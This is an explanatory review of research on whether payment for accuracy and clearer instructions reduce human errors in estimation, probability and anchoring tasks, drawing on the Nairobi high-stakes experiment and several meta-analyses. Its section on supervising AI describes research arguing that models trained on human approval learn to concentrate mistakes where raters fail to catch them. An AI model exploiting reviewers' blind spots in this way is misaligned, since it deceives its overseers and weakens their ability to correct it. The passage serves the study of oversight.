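# Do accuracy incentives and clearer instructions reduce human decision errors?

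## Kinds of decision error, and what pay and instructions can change

People make mistakes when they estimate quantities, judge probabilities, choose between gambles or check somebody else's work. Researchers can try to reduce these mistakes inexpensively by paying people for being right and by explaining the task better. Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about payment. Experimental economists generally presume that participants work harder and do better when good performance earns more. Psychologists tend to believe that volunteers already try hard enough, and that more effort often fails to improve an answer anyway. In economics, performance pay became close to a condition of publication. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found no experiment that didn't pay participants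 for performance.

An accuracy incentive is a payment that depends on whether a person's answer is correct or close to correct. Flat pay does not vary with how well the person does. The stakes are the difference in payment between a right and a wrong answer. If people receive £20 for turning up and 10p for each right answer, the stakes are 10p per question, because they receive the £20 however they answer.

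Averaging many people's answers reduces random error, which scatters around the right answer, but not systematic error, which leans the same way across people. If eleven people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If the question misleads people and cuts each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right about 25% of the time. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and with 101 voters it will be right about 2% of the time.

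### Four sources of error

Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) begin their review of methods for reducing bias with psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1982 distinction between biases that come from the person and biases that come from the task. Understanding the effects of pay and instructions requires a finer division, because they affect at least four kinds of error differently. People may try too little, lack a method for solving the problem, misread the task, or deliberately give an answer that serves some purpose other than accuracy.

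Accuracy incentives most obviously affect effort, but only within limits. Suppose a right answer earns 10p, and a minute of checking raises the chance of being right from 70% to 80%. Checking raises the expected payment from 7p to 8p, so anyone who values a minute of their time at more than 1p will sensibly skip it. If a right answer earns £2, the same check is worth 20p. The value of checking is the payment for a right answer multiplied by the gain in accuracy, so if checking leaves accuracy at 70%, no payment makes it worthwhile. However, people act on the gain they expect, which can differ from the real one. Someone who is certain of a wrong answer sees no reason to check it, whatever the payment, while someone else may work hard for a large bonus on a problem that more thought will not solve.

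A task is effort-responsive when trying harder produces more correct answers. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested how much the effect of bonuses depends on this property. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, at a base payment of 50 cents. In one task, workers looked for 20 spelling errors planted in a short article. A $1 bonus for finding 75% of the errors that other workers found raised the average number found by 1.3. A similar bonus helped workers spot differences between pairs of images. It produced no significant overall gain in transcribing handwriting, where workers on flat pay already got 95.2% of words right. It also didn't help workers transcribe heavily accented speech, although those on flat pay got only 75.4% right and had plenty of room to improve. Workers who spent longer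 on the recordings did no better, whereas each additional minute of proofreading was associated with finding 0.42 more errors.

These are correlations, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and careful people may both take longer and read better. They still justify a cheap pilot on flat pay to see whether slower workers do better work. Whether extra time improves the work also helps to explain why the first crowdwork studies found that pay made no difference to quality. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), those studies used relatively easy tasks, and some may have varied the payment too little to matter.

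Instructions can change effort too, without any change in the money. Requesters on Mechanical Turk may reject work and withhold the base payment, so even flat pay there depends a little on quality. When Ho and colleagues told workers that finding a single error would guarantee the base payment, those with no bonus on offer found 1.5 fewer errors. The researchers therefore model a worker as choosing the quality of work, q, that maximises

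U(q) = p · Pr(base | q) + b · Pr(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, c(q) is the cost of producing work of that quality, and the two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about what quality will earn each payment. A requester can raise p or b, but the wording of the task moves the beliefs. Workers who had to find 25% of the errors that others found located 1.9 more than workers who had to find five, although a quarter of 20 errors is five. They did not know how many errors the article contained, and may have guessed high.

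A bonus or a clearer statement of the rules does little for a person who has no method for solving the problem. In the acquire-a-company problem, a buyer bids for a firm against a seller who knows more about its value, and the best bid is notoriously hard to find. Camerer and Hogarth report that when William Samuelson and Max Bazerman had participants bid for real money, the typical bid did not change, but bids varied more. Teaching the method, rather than only explaining the task, can help. In 1993, Camerer and three co-authors taught participants backward induction, which means solving a bargaining game by starting from its last round, and these participants behaved differently from those who were not taught it. Prizes can even slow people down. In 1962, Sam Glucksberg offered prizes for speed on a puzzle that people solve only by dropping the obvious approach, and solution times rose from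 7.4 to 11.1 minutes.

Misreading the task means acting sensibly on a mistaken idea of the rules or payoffs; economists call it game-form misconception. Someone who mistakenly thinks a quiz deducts marks for wrong answers will leave blanks that cost her money. Doubling the prize for a right answer gives her no reason to doubt her reading of the rules. Clearer instructions can remove the error, and a comprehension check (questions that test whether participants have understood the instructions) can find the people who still make it. The economists Vernon Smith and James Walker advised in 1993 that an experimenter who finds decisions biased enough to contradict a theory should question the instructions first. This is sound advice because one ambiguous sentence can mislead most readers in the same direction, producing a result that looks exactly like a shared bias. Experimenters can explain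 only so much, however, because they are often studying participants' ability to work out the best choices. Instructions therefore usually describe how choices lead to payoffs but not which choices are best.

Some inaccurate answers are deliberate, or at least serve another purpose. In one experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought when the purchase was real. In another, participants repeatedly guessed which of two events would come next. The best strategy is to name the more frequent event every time, but people vary their guesses, perhaps because the task is so dull. They named the more frequent event 70% of the time without pay, rising to 77% and then 93% as the stakes increased. In such cases a bonus works by outweighing the other motive, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone thought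 harder. Telling participants that only accuracy counts should help those who misjudged what the experimenter wanted, but it will do little for those who are bored.

### Skill, effort and the demands of the task

Colin Camerer, an economist, and Robin Hogarth, a behavioural scientist, compared performance to a firm's use of capital and labour to make goods. Labour is mental effort, which depends on pay and on how much people care about the task for its own sake. Capital is skill, which includes know-how, rules of thumb, analytical techniques and experience. Production is how the task turns both into performance. Smith and Walker had put forward a simpler account based on labour alone, in which more pay led to more thought and more thought led to smaller errors. When skill is included, pay should help most on tasks of moderate difficulty, where people have the skill but are holding back effort.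 Easy tasks need so little skill that people do well without a bonus, and very hard ones need skill that nobody acquires in an experiment of one to three hours.

Skill and effort can also substitute for each other. A traveller looking for the cheapest route through a network of towns can laboriously list every possible route or use the trick of working backwards from the destination. Practice has a similar effect. Smith and Walker estimated that one session of experience tightened bids in an auction about as much as a twentyfold rise in pay. On this account, instructions can either tell people what the task requires, so that they can apply skill they already have, or supply skill they lack. Camerer and Hogarth's framework also allows for deliberate inaccuracy, because participants may pursue goals besides money, such as looking generous or pleasing the experimenter.

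Their evidence was a review of 74 experimental studies. Each study varied pay substantially between its own conditions and reported the payments and results in enough detail to classify the effect. They included some studies they happened to know and every article that varied financial incentives in four leading economics journals from 1990 to 1998. They then sorted the results by how higher pay affected average performance. The table below counts the entries in their main list, which includes some papers more than once.

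| What higher pay did | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improved average performance | 22 | Participants recalled 12.0 items from an auditing checklist instead of 9.8 |
| Made no difference to the average | 27 | Accuracy in mental arithmetic was 88% at low pay and 82% at high pay |
| Worsened average performance | 9 | Participants predicting which students won honours abandoned a formula that was right 70% of the time, and did worse |
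| Changed behaviour where no answer is correct | 16 | People dividing money with another participant gave away 48% in a hypothetical choice and 28% in a real one |
| Could not be separated from another change | 8 | Only the paid group heard how the researchers would score their answers |

The most common result was no effect on average performance. Among the 58 entries that have a standard of correctness and no confounding change, 27 show no effect, 22 a gain and 9 a loss. Gains came most often in judgment tasks where more effort helps, and in memory and clerical work. They also came disproportionately from introducing performance pay, while multiplying an existing payment by two, four or twenty seldom improved performance as much.

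Pay had a more consistent effect on the spread of answers. Their variance usually fell when pay rose, even in studies where the average did not move. In one experiment that asked people to value an item, higher pay halved the standard deviation and left the mean unchanged. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that incentives reduce the number of extreme answers from people who were not paying attention. That fits the idea that money mainly removes random error and leaves the average answer where it was, whether or not it was correct. The acquire-a-company bids were an exception, because they spread out under real payment.

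They also concluded that no replicated study had made violations of rational-choice theory disappear by raising pay alone. Critics often said that these anomalies would vanish if enough money were at stake, and several researchers had tried to show this in voting experiments, bargaining games and choices between gambles, without clear success. The conclusion covers research up to 1999. A later experiment in Nairobi used stakes worth a month's income.

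Camerer and Hogarth point out several weaknesses in counting results this way. A small study can miss a real gain and be counted as a null result, whereas a formal meta-analysis, which pools the data, might detect an effect that each study was too small to establish. The distinction between gains and null results is also unclear in some cases. Glenn Harrison's study of the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles, counts as a gain because inconsistent choices fell from 35% to 15%, with a p-value of 0.14. Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott's study of committee decisions counts as a null result, although higher pay moved decisions closer to the theoretical prediction, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.11. A lower p-value means stronger evidence against chance, so the evidence for an effect is, if anything, stronger in the committee study.

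The totals also depend on which tasks researchers chose to study. Six of the null results come from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or refuses it. People's offers reflect their sense of fairness as well as their calculations, and there is no reason to expect a larger pot to change their sense of fairness. If economists had run fewer ultimatum games and more proofreading trials, pay would appear more effective. "Low" and "high" pay are also relative to each study, so one study's low payment may exceed another's high one. For these reasons, 27 out of 58 is not the chance that a bonus will fail in a new task, and the differences between kinds of task are more informative than the totals.

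### Errors in supervising AI systems

People supervise AI systems both during training and in use. During training, raters (people who judge or label a system's output) compare or score its answers, and developers use these judgments as a training signal that pushes the model towards the answers raters prefer. Once the system is in use, people check its answers before relying on them, as a programmer does when she reads AI-written code before running it. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes what can go wrong with raters' judgments. Raters may have idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in their reasoning and moral blind spots, any of which can put systematic error into the training signal. UK AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle establish,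 and that the model knows more about the task than the raters do. The problem is to train the model to produce good outputs despite the raters' errors and lesser knowledge. The institute lists eight sub-problems, including whether to weight raters by their confidence, let them confer or give them more time, but none concerns how to pay raters or word their instructions.

Random rater error is easier to handle than systematic error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same institute, discusses methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot efficiently judge. Such a method can overcome random noise by collecting enough human answers, but when people are systematically wrong about a question, it has to use different questions. Training adds a further danger because the model adapts to its judges. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated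 Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that optimising for human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their claim concerns AI systems that do safety research, and it rests on argument rather than measurement. But the same thing should happen wherever raters share a blind spot, since a wrong answer that they approve earns the same reward as a right one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when people verify the work of models more capable than themselves.

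People checking an AI system's answers can err by accepting a wrong answer (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance). Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time scores 80% with no underreliance. To do better, she must fix more wrong answers than she introduces. An accuracy incentive gives her more reason to tell right answers from wrong ones, but she must still weigh the effort of checking closely against the risk of accepting an error. Later work has modelled this choice formally. The reason for a failure matters as much here as in ordinary judgment. A rater may pass a false statement because she skimmed it, lacks the knowledge to find the fault, thought her job was to judge the style, or wanted to get to the next item sooner.

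## Stakes of a month's income: the Nairobi experiment

In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler summed up the critics' case for higher stakes as "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right", and called it an empirical question. A bonus large enough to matter to an American student costs too much to offer to hundreds of them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), therefore ran the test in Nairobi, where a $130 bonus was more than the typical participant earned in a month.

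Enke and colleagues recruited 1,236 University of Nairobi students through the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics, a laboratory in the city. Each student answered two questions of one kind for flat pay, then two of another kind with a bonus for a right answer. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) in some sessions, a normal amount for a laboratory experiment, and 13,000 shillings ($130) in others. The median student earned 12,000 shillings a month and spent 10,000. The researchers equate the two bonuses with about $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States. They picked one of the two bonus questions at random and paid only for that one, so a right answer was worth 6,500 shillings on average in the high-pay sessions.

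Each session was randomly assigned a standard or high bonus, so comparing the 636 students on standard pay with the 600 on high pay is a proper experiment. Everyone worked for flat pay first, so any difference between flat pay and a bonus could also come from practice or fatigue. Students might also have doubted that such a large bonus was real, but the laboratory has a strict rule against deceiving participants, and about two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact amount on offer. The results are very similar when only those students are included.

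### Four tasks with a tempting wrong answer

Enke and colleagues chose problems that have an objectively correct answer and need only short instructions, to limit confusion about the task itself.

Base-rate neglect is the habit of judging from new evidence while ignoring how common something was to begin with. In one question, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer? The tempting answer is 80%. The right answer divides the women who have cancer and test positive by all the women who test positive:

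(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%. Healthy women so outnumber women with cancer that most positive results are false alarms.

The Nairobi students faced the Wason selection task, which tests contingent thinking, or working out what would follow if something unseen were true. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. A friend who doesn't always tell the truth claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other, and the students must choose which cards to turn over to help show whether he is lying. People often choose the 8 alone, or the 8 and the green card. The right choice is the 8 and the brown card, because only an even number paired with brown breaks the rule. The green card doesn't help, because the rule allows odd numbers to be green too.

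Each question on the Cognitive Reflection Test has an intuitive answer that is wrong. In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5, because if the ball cost 10, the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120.

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students typed in either the first two digits of their birth year (19 or 20) or 100 minus those digits (81 or 80), depending on the last digit of their phone number. One question then asked whether light takes more or fewer minutes than the number they had typed to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and how many minutes it takes. The answer is about 43, and the tempting error is to stay close to the typed number.

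Students given the base-rate or card problems saw one abstract version and one more familiar version. The familiar card problem is set in a bar where anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18. The cards show beer, soda, 16 and 25, and the right choice is beer and 16. The logic is the same as in the colour puzzle. The familiar base-rate problem replaces percentages with counts of women, a change that other researchers have studied separately.

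### More time, little more accuracy

Students on high pay spent an average of 72 seconds, or 39%, longer on each question than students on standard pay. Standard pay did not detectably increase the time spent compared with flat pay. The table compares high pay with standard pay on the five kinds of problem that students could get right or wrong. A base-rate answer counts as correct if it is within five percentage points of the true probability. The upper ends of the intervals come from Enke and colleagues, and the lower ends are approximations based on the intervals' symmetry.

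| Problem | Correct on standard pay | Change on high pay, in percentage points (95% interval) | Extra time on high pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 (2 to 18) | 56 seconds (35%) |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 (−9 to 4) | 142 seconds (47%) |
| Base rates, familiar | 25% | +7.5 (−3 to 18) | 191 seconds (52%) |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 (−13 to 3) | 52 seconds (30%) |
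| Cards, familiar | 59% | +2.8 (−8 to 14) | 29 seconds (28%) |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test is statistically significant. High pay also made students less likely to give the impulsive answer on that test. On the base-rate problems, high pay did not bring students' answers closer, on average, to the correct probability.

To measure anchoring, Enke and colleagues looked at how far students' estimates moved with the anchor. On standard pay, estimates were 4.9 points higher for every 10-point increase in the anchor, so students with a high anchor guessed about 30 points above students with a low one. High pay changed the 4.9-point difference by only 0.2 points (95% interval roughly −1.4 to 1.7), although students spent 24% longer on each question.

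The payouts provide a rough check on these results. On top of a show-up fee of 450 shillings, students earned an average of 32 shillings on standard pay and 3,402 on high pay. These averages imply that about 25% of students won the small bonus and 26% won the large one.

The intervals exclude all but small gains on the two abstract problems, but a gain of 14 or 18 points remains possible on the familiar versions. The uncertainty may be somewhat greater than these intervals suggest, because Enke and colleagues varied pay by session. They accounted for each student answering two questions, but not for any similarity among students in the same session.

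Specialists had expected higher pay to improve performance much more than it did. Enke and colleagues told 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how participants had done on flat pay, and offered $100 for the most accurate predictions of performance at standard and high pay. On average, the forecasters expected performance to rise by about 25% from flat to standard pay, and by another 25% from standard to high pay. More than half of their predictions fell outside the 95% interval around the actual result, and 90% of those were too high.

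### Effort or method

If lack of effort caused these errors, extra effort should have removed a good share of them. High pay did raise effort, at least as measured by time spent, so the experiment also tests the effect of thinking longer. With high pay, participants spent 56 more seconds on the Cognitive Reflection Test and gained 10 points, but they spent 142 more seconds on the abstract base-rate problem without any gain. Within each pay level, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of being right.

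The difference makes sense because some errors are easier to find by checking than others. A student who thinks the ball costs 10 shillings can discover her mistake by adding up the prices. But a student who answers 80% to the cancer question can reread it and find nothing that contradicts her, because 80% is one of the figures in it. To catch the error, she has to ask how many healthy women also test positive, and rereading won't prompt that question unless she already partly knows the method. Enke and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is often conceptual, and that more effort does not easily lead people to the right way of looking at a problem.

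People may sometimes know the right method but fail to see that it applies. At standard pay, students solved the card problem 59% of the time when it was about drinkers in a bar and 19% when it was about numbers and colours. The bar setting raised the success rate by 40 points, while a hundredfold rise in pay raised it by at most about 3 points on the abstract version. The bar version may also be easier because people already know how such rules are enforced and don't have to reason from scratch.

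Other evidence favours teaching over small payments. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) compared several ways of making people reflect in an online experiment with 3,667 participants. One group earned £0.20 for each correct answer on a short reasoning test. Another first answered three questions designed to expose common biases, read an explanation of each, and wrote four sentences about what they had learned. This training raised scores the most, but it also told people to rely on reflection, so we can't attribute the gain to the method alone. The bonus was also small, at most £1 per person.

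Enke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why students stopped when they did. In their 2021 working paper, they suggested that large incentives might fail because the reasoning is difficult or because mental effort is unpleasant. A rough calculation suggests that the unpleasantness of effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If another minute raised the chance of a right answer by one percentage point, it was worth 65 shillings under the high incentive, nearly an hour's income for someone who earns 12,000 shillings in a 160-hour month. Yet nobody used all 100 minutes available. Students may have found further thought unusually unpleasant, but more likely they didn't expect it to help.

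One reason to expect higher pay to have no effect is that students were already confident in their answers. Their average confidence on the card problems was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although only 14% of answers to the abstract version were right. Confidence hardly changed with pay.

The sample gives little reason to distrust the result. Students on flat pay answered 34% of the Cognitive Reflection Test questions correctly, compared with 36% in a large collection of mostly American and European studies. The effect of pay did not clearly vary with grades, intelligence test scores or income. But all the participants were students, and professionals who know the right method but seldom bother to use it might respond more strongly to incentives.

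The bigger limitation is that the students had no chance to learn. They saw two questions of each kind, received no feedback, and could not ask anyone or look anything up. In Camerer and Hogarth's terms, pay could increase their labour but not their skill. Someone whose month's income depended on a medical probability would normally have time to consult a person who knows how to calculate it. The Nairobi result therefore concerns people's first unaided attempt, and large stakes could still reduce errors by leading people to seek help. Biases can persist despite experience and high stakes, however, as field studies cited by Enke and colleagues find among asylum judges, professional golfers and bidders at art auctions. Those studies don't carefully compare high stakes with ordinary ones, so they can't show how much the stakes helped.

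### Pressure from very high pay

A bonus this large could also make people nervous. If nervousness lowered the Nairobi students' accuracy about as much as extra effort raised it, average scores would barely change. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (working paper 2005, published 2009), reports three experiments that looked for this kind of harm.

In the first study, local assistants tested 87 residents of a rural town in India, one at a time, on six games. Each game paid up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the player's group. The highest of these amounts was close to the 495 rupees that the average person in rural India spent in a month. Some games tested concentration, such as repeating a sequence of coloured lights, and others tested motor skill, such as steering a steel ball through a maze. In the last game, players were timed as they packed nine metal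 quarter-circles into a frame. A "very good" score earned the full payment, a "good" score earned half, and anything lower earned nothing.

Players in the 4-rupee and 40-rupee groups won 35% and 37% of the money available to them, while those in the 400-rupee group won 20%. The 400-rupee group reached the "very good" standard in 6% of games, compared with 26% for the 4-rupee group and 22% for the 40-rupee group. In the packing puzzle, nobody in the 400-rupee group reached that standard, while a quarter of the 4-rupee group and a third of the 40-rupee group did.

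The payment thresholds make the decline look steeper than it was. In a game of recalling digits, the average number of correct trials fell from 4.9 at the lowest pay to 4.6 at the highest, but the share of "very good" scores fell from 43% to 21%. The groups were also small, with about 29 people each. The drop in winnings was statistically significant in three of the six games when the highest-paid group was compared with the two lower-paid groups together.

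In the second experiment, 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did two tasks for up to $30 each and again for up to $300 each. With more money at stake, they were faster at alternating between two keys but worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10. They knew how to add, so not knowing the method can't explain the decline. The third experiment kept pay constant and added an audience. Students at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in private and 0.67 in front of the group. In the published abstract, Ariely and colleagues (2009) still conclude that very high rewards harmed performance, "with some important exceptions".

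Pressure of this kind probably explains only a small part of the Nairobi result. Many of the tasks in India and Massachusetts required speed or a steady hand, while the Nairobi students had more time than they used. High pay also improved their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which nerves should have lowered. Accuracy on the two abstract problems did fall slightly, as it would under pressure, but chance could easily produce drops of that size. Enke and colleagues tested no bonus between 130 and 13,000 shillings, so they can't rule out that a moderate one would have raised effort without causing nerves. The only comparable evidence comes from the very different games in India, where players did no better for 40 rupees than for 4.

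### Small gains in the pooled evidence

Meta-analyses of the Cognitive Reflection Test seem to disagree about whether pay helps. In *Cognitive Reflection Test*, a 2015 working paper published in revised form in 2019, Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries. About 15% of the participants could earn money for correct answers. After adjusting for differences between the studies, such as whether the participants were students, the researchers found no significant effect of pay on any of the test's three standard questions.

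However, their estimates are imprecise. They put the effect at −2.6 percentage points on the bat-and-ball question, 0.3 on a question about machines and 4.0 on one about lily pads, each with a standard error of nearly 5 points. On the lily-pad question, a gain as large as the one in Nairobi is well within the margin of error. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also mostly compared paid studies with unpaid ones, and they had no data on how much participants received.

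Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, pooled only experiments that compared paid and unpaid participants directly. Across 2,836 people, they found a small gain from payment, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.21. That is about 10 percentage points on a question that 38% of people get right.

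They also reanalysed the larger dataset. Yechiam (2024) explains in *Behavioral economics enhancers* that two of the studies classed as paid in that dataset did not strictly use money. Excluding them raises the estimated effect of pay from 0.14 to 0.20, and the estimate stays at about that level after adjusting for differences between studies. The two meta-analyses therefore conflict largely because they classified studies differently and made different comparisons.

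Enke and colleagues' Nairobi experiment also found a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations on the same test, but it compared high pay with standard pay, whereas Yechiam and Zeif compared some pay with none. Going from flat to standard pay in Nairobi raised scores by only 3.9 points, which is compatible with no effect and barely compatible with the pooled estimate. It is unclear how much bonus size matters. Yechiam and Zeif report that it had a significant effect in the larger dataset, but Yechiam's later review describes its influence as weak.

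Single experiments often miss effects this small, as Camerer and Hogarth warned. Yechiam calculates that if the true effect size (d) is 0.2, only 17% of studies with 100 participants will find a significant difference.

The same problem affects research on the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, participants read that Linda is outspoken, very bright and concerned about social justice. Many then judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most experiments found no significant effect of pay on this error. When Yechiam and Zeif pooled 11 experiments, they found that pay improved accuracy by d = 0.19, enough to raise it from 45% to about 53%.

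Yechiam argues that pay helps with errors that come from quick associations, as the bat-and-ball and Linda errors seem to. He finds no such benefit for some other tendencies, such as discounting future rewards or asking more for an object than buyers would offer. The Nairobi results are consistent with a limit of this kind. On the familiar base-rate and card problems, the intervals include gains of d = 0.2 or more. On the abstract versions, they reach only about 0.13 for base rates and 0.08 for the cards, even with a hundred times the standard bonus.

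## Anchoring: pay and knowing which way to adjust

In Nairobi, students' estimates stayed just as close to an arbitrary number when a month's income was at stake. This may be because nobody told the students whether the right answer was above or below that number, so they may have had no reason to think that moving further from it would help.

Psychologists have long studied this with questions such as "Is the Mississippi River longer or shorter than 1,200 miles?", followed by "How long is it?" Other people get the same questions with 3,500 miles in place of 1,200. The river is about 2,320 miles long, and people who first consider the larger anchor give longer estimates. A common measure of the anchor's influence is

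(average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

If the two groups' estimates average 3,000 and 1,500 miles, the index is 1,500 / 2,300, or 0.65. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The error is systematic because the 1,200 anchor shifts the estimates of everyone who sees it in the same direction.

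The oldest explanation of anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974, is that people start at the anchor and adjust. They decide whether the answer is higher or lower, move to a new value, and move again if it doesn't seem reasonable. Many values seem reasonable to someone who doesn't know the answer, so people tend to stop too soon. On this account, paying people for accuracy should make them harder to satisfy, and they should move further from the anchor. Decades of experiments found almost no such effect. A 2002 review by Chapman and Johnson concluded that "incentives reduce anchoring very little if at all".

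Many researchers therefore preferred a rival theory, selective accessibility, which holds that asking people whether the Mississippi is 1,200 miles long brings to mind facts that fit a river of about that length, and that they base their estimates on those facts. Under this theory, people don't adjust from the anchor at all, so trying harder wouldn't make them adjust further.

### Anchors that people produce themselves

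The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that both theories were right, but about different anchors. Someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may think of 32°F, the freezing point of water, and adjust downwards. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, they reported that people who described their thinking mentioned adjusting only when they had produced the anchor themselves.

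Epley and Gilovich then tested accuracy incentives and warnings in two experiments, described in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005). Both measures changed people's answers when people had produced the anchor themselves, but not when the experimenter supplied it. The experiment on warnings was small, with 48 people at a Boston-area train station answering six questions of each kind. Epley and Gilovich took the difference as evidence that people make an effortful adjustment only from anchors they produce themselves. If they were right, paying someone to value a house accurately would do nothing to counter the influence of the asking price.

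However, the two sets of questions also differed in how sure people were of which way to adjust. People choose 32°F as a starting point because they know that vodka freezes at a lower temperature, but they may not know whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, asked 105 people how sure they were of the direction on questions from Epley and Gilovich's research. On a scale from 1 to 7, their certainty averaged 5.6 for self-produced anchors and 4.6 for supplied ones.

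### Pay with and without a direction

Simmons and colleagues proposed that people adjust from both kinds of anchor, but that pay makes them adjust further only if they think they haven't adjusted enough. Suppose you have to guess how many hairs a buffalo has, starting from 500,000, and you tentatively say 520,000. If someone then offers you money for accuracy, you have no particular reason to go higher, because you may already have gone too far or in the wrong direction.

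They first tested whether people think this way. In one experiment, 179 students estimated the population of Colorado from an anchor of 10 million and then said whether their estimate was more likely to be too high or too low. Only 31% of those who had to work out the direction themselves thought they had stopped too close to the anchor, compared with 48% of those who knew the answer was below 10 million. Another experiment, with 198 students, didn't tell anyone which way to adjust, but used an anchor that made the direction obvious for some of them. The students estimated Miami's average high temperature in August, and 41% of those given an anchor of 86°F thought they had stopped short of the answer, compared with 60% of those given 10°F.

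In the main test, Simmons and colleagues varied both pay and whether people were told which way to adjust. They gave 249 students ten general-knowledge questions with supplied anchors. Some students read a statement that gave the direction, such as "The length of the Mississippi River is greater than 1,200 miles", while others got the usual question about whether it was longer or shorter than that. Some students in each group could win $100 for the most accurate answers overall. If about half of the 249 were competing, the prize was worth an average of 80 cents each.

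The prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions among students who knew which way to adjust, but had no detectable effect among those who didn't. Three further experiments varied how certain participants were of the direction without telling them what it was. Two used believable or absurd anchors, such as 1995 or 2005 for the year the television comedy *Seinfeld* first aired (1989). In the third, participants produced their own anchor, normal human body temperature, and estimated either the highest temperature ever recorded in a human, which must be above normal, or the average temperature of a bobcat, which could be higher or lower.

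| Experiment | People analysed | Incentive | Effect of pay when the direction was clear | Effect of pay when it was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction stated or not | 249 | $100 for the most accurate person | about +0.4 | about −0.1 |
| Absurd or believable anchors, answers revised | 127 | Better odds of a $50 gift certificate | +0.26 | −0.07 |
| Absurd or believable anchors, separate groups | 57 | $1 for each close answer | about +0.7 | about −0.6 |
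| Human or bobcat temperature, answers revised | 225 | Chance of a $100 gift card | +0.24 | −0.21 |

Each effect is the change in distance from the anchor, in standard deviations. A positive number means that pay moved estimates further from the anchor. The approximate figures were converted from the reported test statistics, assuming groups of equal size. The two experiments with revised answers use a different standard deviation, so their effects are not directly comparable with the others.

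The bobcat result is hard to explain with Epley and Gilovich's account, because the prize led participants to move their estimates back towards an anchor they had come up with themselves. Certainty about which way to adjust explains the pattern better than the source of the anchor does.

A simplified example shows how pay and knowing the direction could work together. Suppose ten people estimate a river's length, starting from an anchor of 1,200 miles. Six guess 1,700 and four guess 900, so the average is 1,380. Pay makes them think again, but they don't know which way to adjust, so half of each group moves 200 miles away from the anchor and half moves 200 miles back towards it. The average stays at 1,380. If they learn that the river is longer than 1,200 miles, the four low guessers switch to 1,700 and the average rises to 1,700. If pay then persuades everyone to go 200 miles further, the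 average reaches 1,900, which is closer to the truth than either change alone would bring it. Knowing the direction corrects the people who went the wrong way, which extra effort could not do, and pay gives people a reason to keep adjusting.

The evidence for the beliefs behind this explanation is more mixed. Even among students in the first experiment who knew which way to adjust, only about half thought they had adjusted too little. Simmons and colleagues concede that this is too few to explain why pay would move estimates further from the anchor. They suspected that some students had taken the anchor as a hint that the answer was nearby. In the Miami experiment, they told everyone that the anchors were uninformative, and a modest majority of those who were sure of the direction then thought they had adjusted too little.

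People who know which way to adjust can still stop early because they avoid adjustments that seem extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found this in seven studies with 5,279 participants. People were less likely to move past a given amount when it was close to the largest adjustment allowed.

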